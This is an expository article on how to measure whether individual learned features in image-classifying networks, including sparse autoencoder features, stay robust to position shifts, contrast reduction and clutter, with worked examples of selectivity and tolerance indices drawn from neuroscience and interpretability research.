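# How robust individual learned visual features are to clutter, contrast changes and position shifts

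## Learned features and the image changes that disturb them

A learned feature, in a neural network that classifies images, is an input pattern that some part of the network responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle, a curve, a wheel or a dog's head. The network learns these patterns as training adjusts its weights (often many millions of numbers) until its answers fit a large collection of pictures. Researchers usually describe a feature by what makes it respond most, and the pictures that do so tend to show the object large and clear. A feature is robust to the extent that it still responds when the object is elsewhere in the frame, the contrast is low, or other things surround the object.

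Much of the vocabulary comes from neuroscience. Single neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, also respond to particular shapes. Physiologists had to define what it means for such a neuron to "tolerate" a change in the image.

### From pixels to layers of activations

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers. A network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations.

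A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights, to the layer below. At each position, the network multiplies each activation under the filter by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (this last step is the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU). Each filter uses the same weights at every position and produces one map, called a channel, that is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs and zero in most other places. VGG-16, a convolutional network of the 2010s, has 13 of these layers, with 512 channels in the last. Three further layers then combine all positions and produce one score per class.

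Deeper features are built from shallower ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trace a dog-head detector back to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector back to detectors for wheels and windows. The weights between two such features vary by position, so the earlier feature raises the later one's response where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. A response can therefore fall because the image has lost something that raises it or gained something that lowers it.

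A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector) and adds a code for the patch's position. In each layer, attention mixes into every patch's vector a weighted blend of the other patches' vectors, with weights that the network computes afresh for each image. A small network then processes each patch separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. The transformer therefore has one activation vector per patch at every layer. Clutter far from a patch can affect that patch's vector in the first layer, because attention can carry information across the whole image, whereas an early convolutional filter responds only to a small window.

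In the weakest sense, saying that part of a network "detects" dogs means only that high activations and dogs tend to occur together. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measure this with a score. For each channel, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images, and mark the region of each image above that level. A separate model outlines objects, parts, materials and colours in the same images, covering 1,825 concepts. The score for a concept is the area where the marked region and the outline overlap, divided by the total area that they cover together. They name the channel after the concept with the highest score. The best match can still be loose, as with the channel they call an airplane detector, which scores 9.0% for airplanes.

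*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al.), a follow-up to *Zoom In*, sets a stricter standard by dividing the statement "this neuron detects curves" into several claims. Causality means that the curve itself drives the response, rather than something that happens to accompany curves. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many radii, colours and brightnesses, and purity means that it has no second, unrelated job. A fourth claim, about families of neurons, is discussed below. Robustness to position, contrast and clutter is part of generality, and evidence for the other claims does not establish it.

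### Units, directions and sparse autoencoder features

The simplest candidate for "the feature" is a unit, meaning a single neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel averaged over its positions to give one number per image. The network's design already defines its units, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they rule out a subtle property shared by all three. If such a unit's response stays the same when a cat moves and a car enters the image, it is hard to say what has been robust.

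The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer learns to represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. This suggests that a feature may correspond to a direction in activation space rather than a single unit. If a layer's activations form a vector $\mathbf{x}$, a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is a list of weights, one per unit, and the response along it is the weighted sum $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

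There are infinitely many directions, so someone has to choose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the choice by learning a dictionary. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, it takes a patch's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

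The list $f(\mathbf{x})$ is much longer than $\mathbf{x}$ (24,576 entries in some dictionaries), and each entry is one SAE feature. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$ and penalises the sum of the entries, so that only a few are active at a time. Each entry adds its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this variant to every layer of three transformers.

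These details affect how robust an SAE feature appears. A dog feature can fall to zero because the dog has faded from the network's activations, but also because the activations have dipped slightly below the level needed to pass the encoder's ReLU. In the variant that keeps only the $k$ largest entries, a dog entry can be removed even though its own value is unchanged, if a new object in the image adds enough larger entries. Normalization can have the opposite effect and hide a real change in the activations. Stevens and colleagues subtract the average activation vector and rescale the remainder to length 1 before training. If a tester does the same, a change that shrinks the whole remainder evenly does not alter the SAE features.

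The literature uses "feature" loosely. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good for, applies the word to any single dimension of a layer's output as well as to SAE activations, and uses "interpretable feature" only for one whose values track a single concept. Readers can't fully interpret a claim about a network's "dog feature" without knowing which layer it is in and whether it is a unit, a direction or an SAE entry.

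### A dog on a lawn, moved, faded and joined by a bicycle

A nuisance transformation is a change to an image that leaves the object's identity the same. In a photograph of a dog in the middle of a lawn, for example, adding clutter, changing the contrast and shifting the dog's position are all nuisance transformations.

A position shift puts the dog near the left edge instead, changing the coordinates of its pixels but not their values. One way to do this is to slide the whole photograph, which also moves the lawn and exposes an empty strip that has to be filled. The other is to cut the dog out and paste it elsewhere, which keeps the lawn in place but leaves a hole and a seam. A feature may react to the strip or the seam.

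A contrast change pulls every pixel towards a middle grey. A pixel with value $x$ becomes $m + c\,(x-m)$, where $m$ is the grey level and $c$ sets the contrast, from $c=0$ for a uniformly grey image to $c=1$ for the original. At $c=0.2$ the dog looks as though it is standing in fog, because its outlines stay in place but have only a fifth of their original strength.

Clutter is the presence of other objects around the target. For example, adding a bicycle beside a dog clutters the image without changing any of the dog's pixels. An object placed beside the target in this way is called a flanker. A bicycle in front of the dog would instead cause occlusion, which removes information about the dog as well as adding something else.

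Position shifts and contrast changes are easier to specify than clutter. A shift needs two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, and a contrast change needs one. Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, point out that clutter has no such scale, because the number of objects one might add is unlimited. Researchers can therefore test a feature only against particular clutter, such as a bicycle at a set distance on one side.

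### Invariance, equivariance and two kinds of tolerance

A response $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ of an image $x$ if the transformation does not change it, so that $f(Tx)=f(x)$. It is equivariant if the transformation produces a matching change $T'$ in the response, so that $f(Tx)=T'f(x)$. The map of a dog-head channel, for example, is nearly equivariant to position. If the dog moves left, the bright spot in the map moves left too. Averaging the map over all positions gives a single number that is nearly invariant, because the average does not depend on where the bright spot is. The same channel can therefore count as equivariant or invariant depending on whether the tester records the map or its average.

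A family of units can be equivariant to a change even if its individual units are not invariant to it. As a curve rotates, the curve detector for its old orientation gradually stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts. The family as a whole still detects the curve, even though each detector looks fragile under rotation on its own.

Clutter fits this scheme less well, because adding an object such as a bicycle to an image has no obvious corresponding transformation $T'$ of the responses. Invariance to clutter is easy to define, though. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes it as a winner-take-all rule, in which a neuron responds to a group of objects as if only its preferred object were present.

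Exact invariance is rare, so physiologists measure degrees of tolerance, of which there are two kinds. Absolute tolerance is the share of a feature's response to its preferred input that remains after the transformation. Relative tolerance is how well the feature keeps the same order of preference among inputs, regardless of how the size of its response changes. The example below uses invented responses for a feature that prefers dogs.

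| Object in the picture | Original | Faded | Bicycle added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Fox | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Mug | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Fading halves the feature's response to the dog, so its absolute tolerance is 0.5. The order of its responses doesn't change, and the correlation between the first two columns, a common measure of relative tolerance, is 1. With the bicycle, absolute tolerance is high, because the feature keeps 90% of its response to the dog, but relative tolerance is low. The feature now responds most to a mug, and the correlation with the original column is about −0.16. Published values of absolute tolerance also depend on the exact index. The one used in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (Zhivago and Arun, 2016) would give 0.67 for the halving caused by fading.

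Researchers disagree about whether absolute or relative tolerance matters more. Zoccolan and colleagues focus on absolute tolerance because it measures what a single neuron can contribute to recognition without further processing. Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter "Invariant" Object Recognition?*, argue that order of preference is what matters, since a population of neurons that keep their order can support recognition even when each neuron's response shrinks considerably. Suppose that a later stage labels a picture "dog" whenever the feature exceeds 8. This rule works on the original pictures in the table but fails on the faded ones, where the dog scores only 5, although a cut-off of 4 would still separate the dog from everything else. Relative tolerance therefore preserves the information, but a network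 with fixed weights may not be able to use it.

### Whether the feature responds, the network answers and the label fits

If adding the bicycle reduces the dog-head feature to a third of its former value, the network may still recognise the dog, and the feature may still be a dog-head feature.

The network's answer depends on its readout, the later weights that turn feature responses into class scores. In the simplest case, each class's score is a weighted sum of responses plus a constant, and the network picks the class with the highest score. If every response halves, the weighted sums halve too, and the same class wins unless the constants are large. If only the dog-head feature weakens, features for fur, paws or even lawn may be enough to keep the answer "dog". Sometimes the dog features hold steady, but a bicycle in the picture raises the score for "bicycle" above the score for "dog".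 A benchmark that allows one correct label per picture would count that as an error, though a person might call it a fair answer. Because a unit's response alone can't show whether the unit matters to an answer, Bau and colleagues force the unit to output zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged and check which classes the network recognizes less accurately.

A feature's human label is also separate from the feature itself, because people attach it afterwards. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes a unit whose best match among standard concepts is "cat" but which appears to respond to whiskers pointing left. If the cat is turned round, a tester who trusts the label will record a failure of tolerance, even though what the unit responds to hasn't changed. The same mistake is possible with SAE features. Stevens and colleagues searched one model for a "Brazil"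 feature and found a candidate that did respond to Brazilian scenes but responded most strongly to images of lamps. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), labels taken from the strongest images work when a feature responds to something in one place, but can mislead when the feature depends on what is elsewhere in the picture. An added bicycle may be part of what such a feature responds to, so a tester can't assume that it is clutter.

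### Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

For whole networks, "robustness" usually means accuracy on altered images, but the term covers two quite different measures. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over many images degraded in ordinary ways, such as noise, blur or low contrast, that don't depend on the network. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images altered slightly in the way that harms the network most. An attacker who can usually inspect the weights searches for a change $\delta$ to the pixels, no larger than a small limit $\varepsilon$, that turns a right answer into a wrong one. The altered image often looks the same to a person.

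The faded dog counts as a corruption. The moved dog and the dog with a bicycle fit neither category well, because the picture isn't degraded and the change isn't slight. A good score in either category is therefore at best indirect evidence of robustness to position shifts and clutter.

The distinction also applies to single features. *Curve Detectors* calls the features it studies fragile because barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve can shift their responses by several standard deviations, even though they are largely unaffected by brightness and colour. Average and worst-case results can also differ for changes that anyone would notice. A tester who tries the bicycle in forty places and reports the result for the one that disrupted the feature most has run a small adversarial search, and that result is not comparable with someone else's average over forty places.

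## Choosing a feature and measuring its specificity and tolerance

Testing a feature takes four steps: choosing the feature, finding inputs that activate it, measuring its specificity on one set of images, and then measuring its tolerance on another. The order matters because the images chosen at one step can bias the measurements at the next. Every index below is computed only from the feature's responses to a known set of images, so the same formulas work for a unit, a direction or an SAE feature.

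### Choosing the feature and finding what drives it

Choosing a feature includes choosing how to reduce its values at many positions to one number. For a convolutional channel, this could be the average of the map, its maximum or the value at one fixed position. The average and maximum are nearly invariant to position, so a position test on either mostly measures the effect of pooling. The value at a fixed position drops as soon as the object leaves the window of pixels that feeds that position. Pooled and fixed-position measurements are both valid, but their results aren't comparable.

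The simplest way to find inputs that drive a feature is to run a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by response. Zoccolan and colleagues did the equivalent for neurons in monkey cortex, showing each neuron more than 200 images. They kept the object that evoked the strongest response as the "reference object" and six objects that evoked very weak responses as flankers for the clutter test. At that stage each image had appeared only two to four times, and with more repetitions some of the chosen objects turned out not to be the most or least effective.

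A network has no such noise, since it normally gives the same response to the same pixels every time, but choosing the photograph with the highest response out of a million causes a related problem. Its pose, cropping, lighting and background all happen to suit the feature, so almost any change will lower the response, and using it as the reference will make the feature look fragile. Several ordinary photographs of the preferred object make a fairer baseline.

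The alternative is to synthesize an image by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to make the response as high as possible. A single image made this way may not show which changes the feature tolerates. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, using two kinds of cell from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes only when the light and dark bars are in particular places, while a complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bars fall. Synthesis produces a single striped patch for either cell, so the two look identical.

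Their remedy is to search for a batch of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ at once, maximising

$$\sum_i y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i)+\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $y$ is the unit's response, $P$ is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and $d$ is the distance between two images, measured in the activations of the preceding layer. The last term pushes the two most similar images in the batch apart. Cadena and colleagues used the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average response above 90% of its maximum. In VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, they found one unit that responded to a dark grid regardless of the position and orientation of its lines. Another unit responded to circular shapes of many colours and sizes, but only in one particular place. A tester could therefore predict that the second unit, but not the first, would fail a position test.

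### Specificity on one set of images

The sparseness index measures how few of the images in a set account for a feature's response. For responses $R_1,\dots,R_n$ to $n$ images, it is

$$S=\frac{1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i\right)^2\Big/\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i^2\right)}{1-\frac{1}{n}}.$$

The fraction inside the numerator is the square of the average response divided by the average of the squared responses. If the response to every image is the same, the fraction is 1 and $S=0$. If the responses to five images are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the square of the average is 4 and the average of the squares is 20, so the fraction is 0.2. The numerator and denominator are then both 0.8, which gives $S=1$. For responses of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the square of the average is 36 and the average of the squares is 44, which gives $S\approx 0.23$.

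Doubling every response leaves $S$ unchanged, but adding a constant does not. If the first feature had a background response of 10, its responses would be 20, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and $S$ would drop from 1 to 0.125 although the feature still singles out the same image. Negative responses are a worse problem because they can cancel positive ones in the average and push $S$ above 1. This matters for directions in a transformer's residual stream, where responses take both signs. Zoccolan and colleagues checked for background effects by subtracting each neuron's lowest response before computing the index, which is sensible for networks too.

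The class selectivity index needs labelled images. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the feature's mean response to its best class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean response to everything else, then

$$\text{class selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

If a unit's mean response is 6 for its best class and 2 for the rest, its index is $(6-2)/(6+2)=0.5$. Some researchers add this index to the training objective to make a network more or less class-selective. Because the index uses only means, it can't distinguish a unit that responds with 6 to every dog from one that responds with 60 to one dog in ten and 0 to the rest.

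Any specificity figure is relative to the images behind it. A dog-head feature looks very specific among dogs, mugs and chairs and unspecific among forty breeds of dog. Zoccolan and colleagues therefore also measured selectivity within small families of similar shapes, such as five blends of two car models, using

$$\text{morph tuning}=\frac{n-\sum_i R_i/R_{\max}}{n-1}.$$

This index also runs from 0 to 1, but its values aren't equivalent to sparseness values. Responses of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 score 0.5 on this index and 0.23 on sparseness, so comparing papers requires first checking which index each one used.

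### Tolerance on another set

Zoccolan and colleagues define a separate tolerance index for each transformation. Position tolerance is a width. They showed the reference object at nine heights in the visual field, subtracted background activity and fitted a bell curve to the responses. If $d$ is the distance from the best position and $R_0$ the response there, the curve and the index are

$$R(d)\approx R_0\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \text{position tolerance}=2\sigma.$$

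A feature whose response falls to 61% of its peak when the object is 20 pixels from the preferred position has $\sigma=20$ and a position tolerance of 40 pixels. The researchers left out neurons whose responses fitted the Gaussian curve badly. For a feature with a flat or two-peaked profile, reporting the responses themselves is better.

Contrast tolerance is the average share of the response that remains at reduced contrast:

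$$\text{contrast tolerance}=\left\langle \frac{R_{\text{test contrast}}}{R_{\text{original contrast}}}\right\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean an average over the contrasts tested. A feature that gives 10 at the original contrast and 6, 4 and 2 at three lower ones has a contrast tolerance of $(0.6+0.4+0.2)/3=0.4$. Milder contrasts would have given a higher figure, so the index means little without them.

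Clutter tolerance compares the response to a pair of objects with the responses to each object alone:

$$\text{clutter tolerance}=\left\langle\frac{R_{\text{pair}}-R_{\text{flanker}}}{R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{flanker}}}\right\rangle,$$

averaged over flankers. With the target at 10, the flanker at 2 and the pair at 6, it is $(6-2)/(10-2)=0.5$. A value of 1 means that the flanker had no effect, and a value above 1 means that it raised the response. A value of 0.5 is what results if the feature averages its responses to the two objects, as it does here.

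The simpler ratio of the pair response to the target response, 0.6 in this example, can make a feature look robust when the flanker supplied much of the response. Suppose that the flanker alone drives the feature to 8 and the feature still averages, so that the pair gives 9. The simple ratio rises to 0.9, while the index is still $(9-8)/(10-8)=0.5$. However, the index's denominator shrinks as the flanker becomes more effective, so small errors in the measured responses have a larger effect. For most of their analyses, Zoccolan and colleagues kept only flankers that produced at most half of the target's response.

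All three indices measure absolute tolerance. For relative tolerance, they take the difference between the responses to an effective and an ineffective object and divide it by the average of the two standard deviations:

$$d'=\frac{R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{flanker}}}{(\sigma_{\text{target}}+\sigma_{\text{flanker}})/2}.$$

If the mean responses to two objects are 10 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 4. If a shift reduces the means to 5 and 1 with the same spread, $d'$ falls to 2. A negative $d'$ would mean that the preference had reversed. A neuron's standard deviation is measured over repeated presentations of one picture. A network gives the same response to a picture every time, so its standard deviation has to be measured over different photographs of each object.

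Specificity and tolerance should be measured on different photographs. Suppose a feature's response is 2 to each of four objects, 10 to its preferred object, and 5 to the preferred object after fading. Its sparseness is 0.55 and its contrast tolerance is 0.5. If the unfaded photograph of the preferred object happened to produce an unusually high response of 20, while the faded version still produced 5, sparseness would rise to 0.78 and contrast tolerance would fall to 0.25. The feature would look both more specific and less tolerant because of one photograph. Across hundreds of features, this effect would create a spurious link between the two properties.

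Zoccolan and colleagues avoided this by splitting the presentations of the reference object, so that no response entered both measures. They also simulated neurons with the recorded response rates and random noise, gave every simulated neuron the same rule for combining two objects, and ran the full analysis 500 times to see what correlation between sparseness and clutter tolerance would appear by chance. A tester can easily run the same check on a network by making up features with known tolerance and seeing whether the analysis finds that specificity predicts fragility when it shouldn't.

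### Firing rates and variance ratios

The indices so far describe how a feature responds to one preferred object. Other measures pool many images and transformations into a single score. The oldest for deep networks is from Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They say that a unit "fires" when its response exceeds a threshold, and they set the threshold separately for each unit so that it fires on 1% of random inputs. The score is

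$$\text{invariance score}=\frac{L}{G},$$

where $G$ is the global firing rate, the share of random inputs on which the unit fires, and $L$ is the local firing rate, the share of transformed versions of its best inputs on which it fires. A unit that fires on 60% of the transformed versions scores $0.6/0.01=60$, and the highest possible score at this threshold is 100. The denominator deals with units that are always active. A unit stuck at one value fires on everything, so $L$ and $G$ are both 1 and the score is only 1.

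Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to early networks that learned without labels. One test used shifted striped patterns. Another used video at 60 frames per second and treated the same patch up to five frames earlier or later as its transformed version. The second layer of a convolutional network scored 95.3 on shifted stripes and 23.0 on videos of natural scenes in motion. Both tests involve changes in position, so the score depends heavily on what is moving. The researchers scored a whole network by averaging only its best units (the top 20% in one experiment), reasoning that a good network might use some units for identity and others for position, so a network's score doesn't show how its typical unit performs.

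Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) argue in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that nothing justifies the choice of 1%, and that the idea of firing has limited value for modern networks. Their measure has no threshold and starts from a table with one row per image and one column per transformation, such as this one with invented responses.

| Image | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
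| Dog | 10 | 6 |
| Mug | 2 | 2 |

Transformation variance is the variance along each row, averaged over the images. Here the rows have variances of 8 and 0, so it is 4. Sample variance is the variance down each column, averaged over the transformations. The columns have variances of 32 and 8, so it is 20. The normalized variance is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{normalized variance}=\frac{\text{transformation variance}}{\text{sample variance}}=\frac{4}{20}=0.2.$$

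A value of 0 means complete invariance, and a value of 1 means that transforming an image changes the response about as much as swapping it for another image. For a convolutional channel, Quiroga and colleagues average each variance over the map's positions before taking the ratio, because ratios at single positions can vary widely.

The measure is easy to compute, but it is very sensitive to the choice of images. If a second dog that scores 9 and then 5 replaces the mug, the first dog's score drops no more than before, but the normalized variance rises from 0.2 to 16, because the transformation variance is 8 and the sample variance is now only 0.5. Comparing features therefore requires testing them all on the same varied set of images.

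### Errors that produce false robustness or fragility

A unit whose response never changes looks invariant. If it always responds at 3, it has a contrast tolerance of 1 and a transformation variance of 0, as a perfect detector would. Its sparseness and sample variance are also 0, which distinguishes it from a perfect detector. Quiroga and colleagues assign such units a normalized variance of 1 by convention, since 0 divided by 0 is undefined. They treat a unit that responds only to transformed images as a separate anomaly. Such units appear near the edges of the map when every training picture has a black border and the shifted pictures don't. The simplest safeguard is to require a minimum response to the reference object before measuring tolerance. Zoccolan and colleagues set this minimum at 10 spikes per second.

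A bad threshold makes a gradual decline look all or nothing. If a shift lowers a response from 10 to 6, the feature passes completely with a threshold of 5 and fails completely with a threshold of 7. Because a small change in the threshold can reverse the result, the score should be computed at several thresholds. A threshold can also be far too low for what the feature is supposed to detect. Many of these networks learned from ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A single breed of dog makes up about 0.1% of those images, so if a unit fires on 1% of them, at least nine of every ten images it fires on must show something other than that breed.

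Judging a unit by its top-activating images tends to overstate its specificity, and the dispute over "object detectors" shows by how much. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit in AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, and asked people what the images had in common. They called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its images showed the same kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested AlexNet units on all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The results below are for one unit that would qualify as a Monarch butterfly detector.

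| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the top 60 images that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarch images that reach the top 60 | 0.05 |
| Share of Monarch images with a response of exactly zero | 0.06 |

The top 60 photographs include 59 Monarchs, but the collection has 1,241 Monarchs, and the unit's responses to them range from zero to its maximum. The class selectivity index does not reflect this spread. The unit gives zero to most photographs, so its mean response to other classes is close to zero, and the index approaches 1 however widely the responses to Monarchs vary.

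Gale and colleagues also found that, at the threshold that best separates Monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. Much of this is because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. Even if only a tenth of the other images passed the threshold, there would be about 72,000 of them, against at most 1,241 Monarchs. The share of Monarchs that reach the top 60 is also low partly because 60 places can't hold 1,241 images. Rarity doesn't explain the wide spread of responses to Monarchs, which is the better argument against the name "detector". Gale and colleagues accept that the name is partly a matter of terminology, and that the unit responds to something more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

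This unit gives zero for 72 unaltered butterfly photographs, which matters more for a robustness test than the unit's name. If it also gives zero after a butterfly is moved, the move may not be the cause. The tester needs to know the range of responses to unaltered photographs of the object before attributing any loss to the transformation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) avoids relying on the top images by dividing a feature's responses, from zero to the highest observed, into ten equal intervals and drawing random examples from each. This takes hardly more work than collecting the top 60 images and shows whether the same kind of object also produces the weaker responses.

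Synthesized images don't settle the matter either. Gale and colleagues showed people images made to activate AlexNet units as strongly as possible. For only about 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the next layer did at least 80% of viewers see a recognizable object. Even for these units, the object people named often differed from the one in the photograph that activated the unit most.

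### Comparing with an untrained network

A trained network's features may be tolerant simply because of the network's architecture. The control is to repeat the whole procedure on the same network with random weights and compare the results.

Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it computer-rendered objects from nine classes. Of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer, on average 565 responded significantly more to toilets than to the other classes and to scrambled images. There were 339 such units for sofas and 294 for monitors, but only about 30 per class for the remaining six. As a group, the toilet units kept their preference over a range of viewpoints about 105° wide, more than pixel similarity could explain. A researcher who found these units in a trained network could easily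 have credited training with their selectivity and tolerance.

Cheon and colleagues classed a unit as invariant to viewpoint when a statistical test found no significant difference between its responses to five viewpoints. But such a test can also miss a real difference when the responses are noisy or there are few images. With 50 images per viewpoint, some of the roughly 100 "invariant" toilet units may just have noisy responses. The objects were also plain and carefully matched, and the study covers viewpoint rather than clutter or contrast.

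Cadena and colleagues found that all 256 units they examined in one of the middle layers of VGG-19 were more invariant than units in the same network with random weights. In the trained network, they could increase the smallest difference between images in a batch by a factor of between 2 and 100 while keeping 90% of the response, but they couldn't do this in the random network. Their finding that training raises the general level of tolerance is compatible with Cheon and colleagues' finding that some untrained units pass a test for selectivity and tolerance. The tester therefore has to show that tolerant features are more numerous, or more tolerant, than in the untrained network.

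### When a sibling feature takes over

A feature may stop responding because a neighbouring feature now responds instead, as happens with the curve detectors of InceptionV1 (a convolutional network from 2014) when a curve rotates. The procedure so far has treated any such drop in response as a loss. Gorton trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found curve features that also each cover a narrow range of orientations. Some closely matched known curve neurons, and others covered orientations that had no dedicated neuron.

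Gorton also found that the boundaries between SAE features depend on how the SAE was trained. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE divided it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton trained more SAEs on the same network with a stronger penalty on activity, the feature for both curves weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. The tolerance measured for any of these features therefore depends partly on the penalty used to train the SAE.

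Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that all these curve features are pieces of one thing. They replace the SAE's single directions with blocks of several directions each. A block-sparse featurizer, as they call it, rebuilds the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\sum_{g}\mathbf{z}_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$ and $\mathbf{z}_g$ is a short list of numbers, one per direction. In two of their three versions, only the $k$ blocks with the largest lengths $\lVert\mathbf{z}_g\rVert$ stay active. The length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the mixture of numbers within $\mathbf{z}_g$ shows which variety of it is present. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation.

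Measuring only one direction of a block can greatly change its measured tolerance. Suppose a made-up block has two directions, and a curve at angle $\theta$ gives $\mathbf{z}=(10\cos\theta,\;10\sin\theta)$. The block holds (10, 0) at 0° and (0, 10) at 90°. A tester who records only the first direction sees the response fall from 10 to 0 and reports a tolerance of 0. But the length of $\mathbf{z}$ is 10 at every angle, so the block's tolerance is 1. The real block is more complicated, with 89% of its variation in three patterns that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn.

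Rotation is the clearest case, but a layer could also have one feature for dog heads on the left of the frame and another for dog heads on the right. A tester can check for this by recording the activation of every feature in the layer before and after the change. If one feature's activation falls and that of another with similar preferred images rises, the layer still contains the information, though the readout may not weight the two features equally.

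Fel and colleagues regard the splitting as an artefact of the SAE. That is reasonable for the SAE features, but the curve neurons are also narrow, and they are part of the network itself. A block also covers more inputs than any one of its directions, so it will often be more tolerant simply because it is less specific, and its specificity needs to be measured separately. Still, the evidence for blocks goes beyond curves. In DINOv3, a recent vision model trained without labels, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and the average block used between two and four dimensions even when allowed 16. The best single block for an ImageNet class also identified that class better than the best SAE feature did.

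Another DINOv3 block tracked how brightly the sun lit a scene, regardless of the object in it. Its response should change with the light, so it would be a mistake to count that change as a failure of tolerance.

### How far to trust the labels of vision SAE features

Researchers testing an SAE feature usually start from a label such as "branches" or "water" and choose test images to match. The label is a prediction about when the feature will respond, so it can be checked. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) checked such labels for 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image collection.

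They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model then proposed a label for the feature, based on the captions from five images that strongly activated it and the feature's response in each square. Using only that label and the captions from ten new images, the language model predicted the feature's responses. Five of the new images strongly activated the feature and five were chosen at random. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, so a perfect label would score 1 and a label with no predictive value would score 0.

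Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. If the best score is treated as a single correlation, the label accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the response. The labels did carry some information, since shuffling the captions in one setting lowered the score from 0.35 to about −0.01. But a tester who picks images by label alone will often test the feature on things that never activated it.

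Several things may make these scores too pessimistic. The captions omit visual detail, so a feature for a precise texture could score badly because no caption mentions the texture. Some of the dictionaries were also hardly sparse. About half of all entries were active at once in the simplest type, compared with fewer than 1% in the type with the best score. The comparison with people was also small. Sixteen volunteers labelled just two features, and across 14 images their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

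No easier check can yet replace the test on new images. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with standard measures of SAE quality, including how well the SAE rebuilds the activations and how closely the images that activate a feature resemble one another, and found no strong correlation with any of them. Nearly all the SAEs rebuilt the activations with over 90% of the variance explained, including those whose labels predicted almost nothing.

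## Testing features under position shifts

A position test moves a feature's preferred object around the frame and records how the response changes. It takes two sweeps, because small and large shifts disturb features for different reasons. In the fine sweep, the object moves one pixel at a time, over at least the image distance between neighbouring positions on the feature map. After VGG-16's last pooling step that distance is 32 pixels, because each of the five pooling steps halves the map's width. In the coarse sweep, the object moves in steps of perhaps 20 pixels across the whole frame, including the edges.

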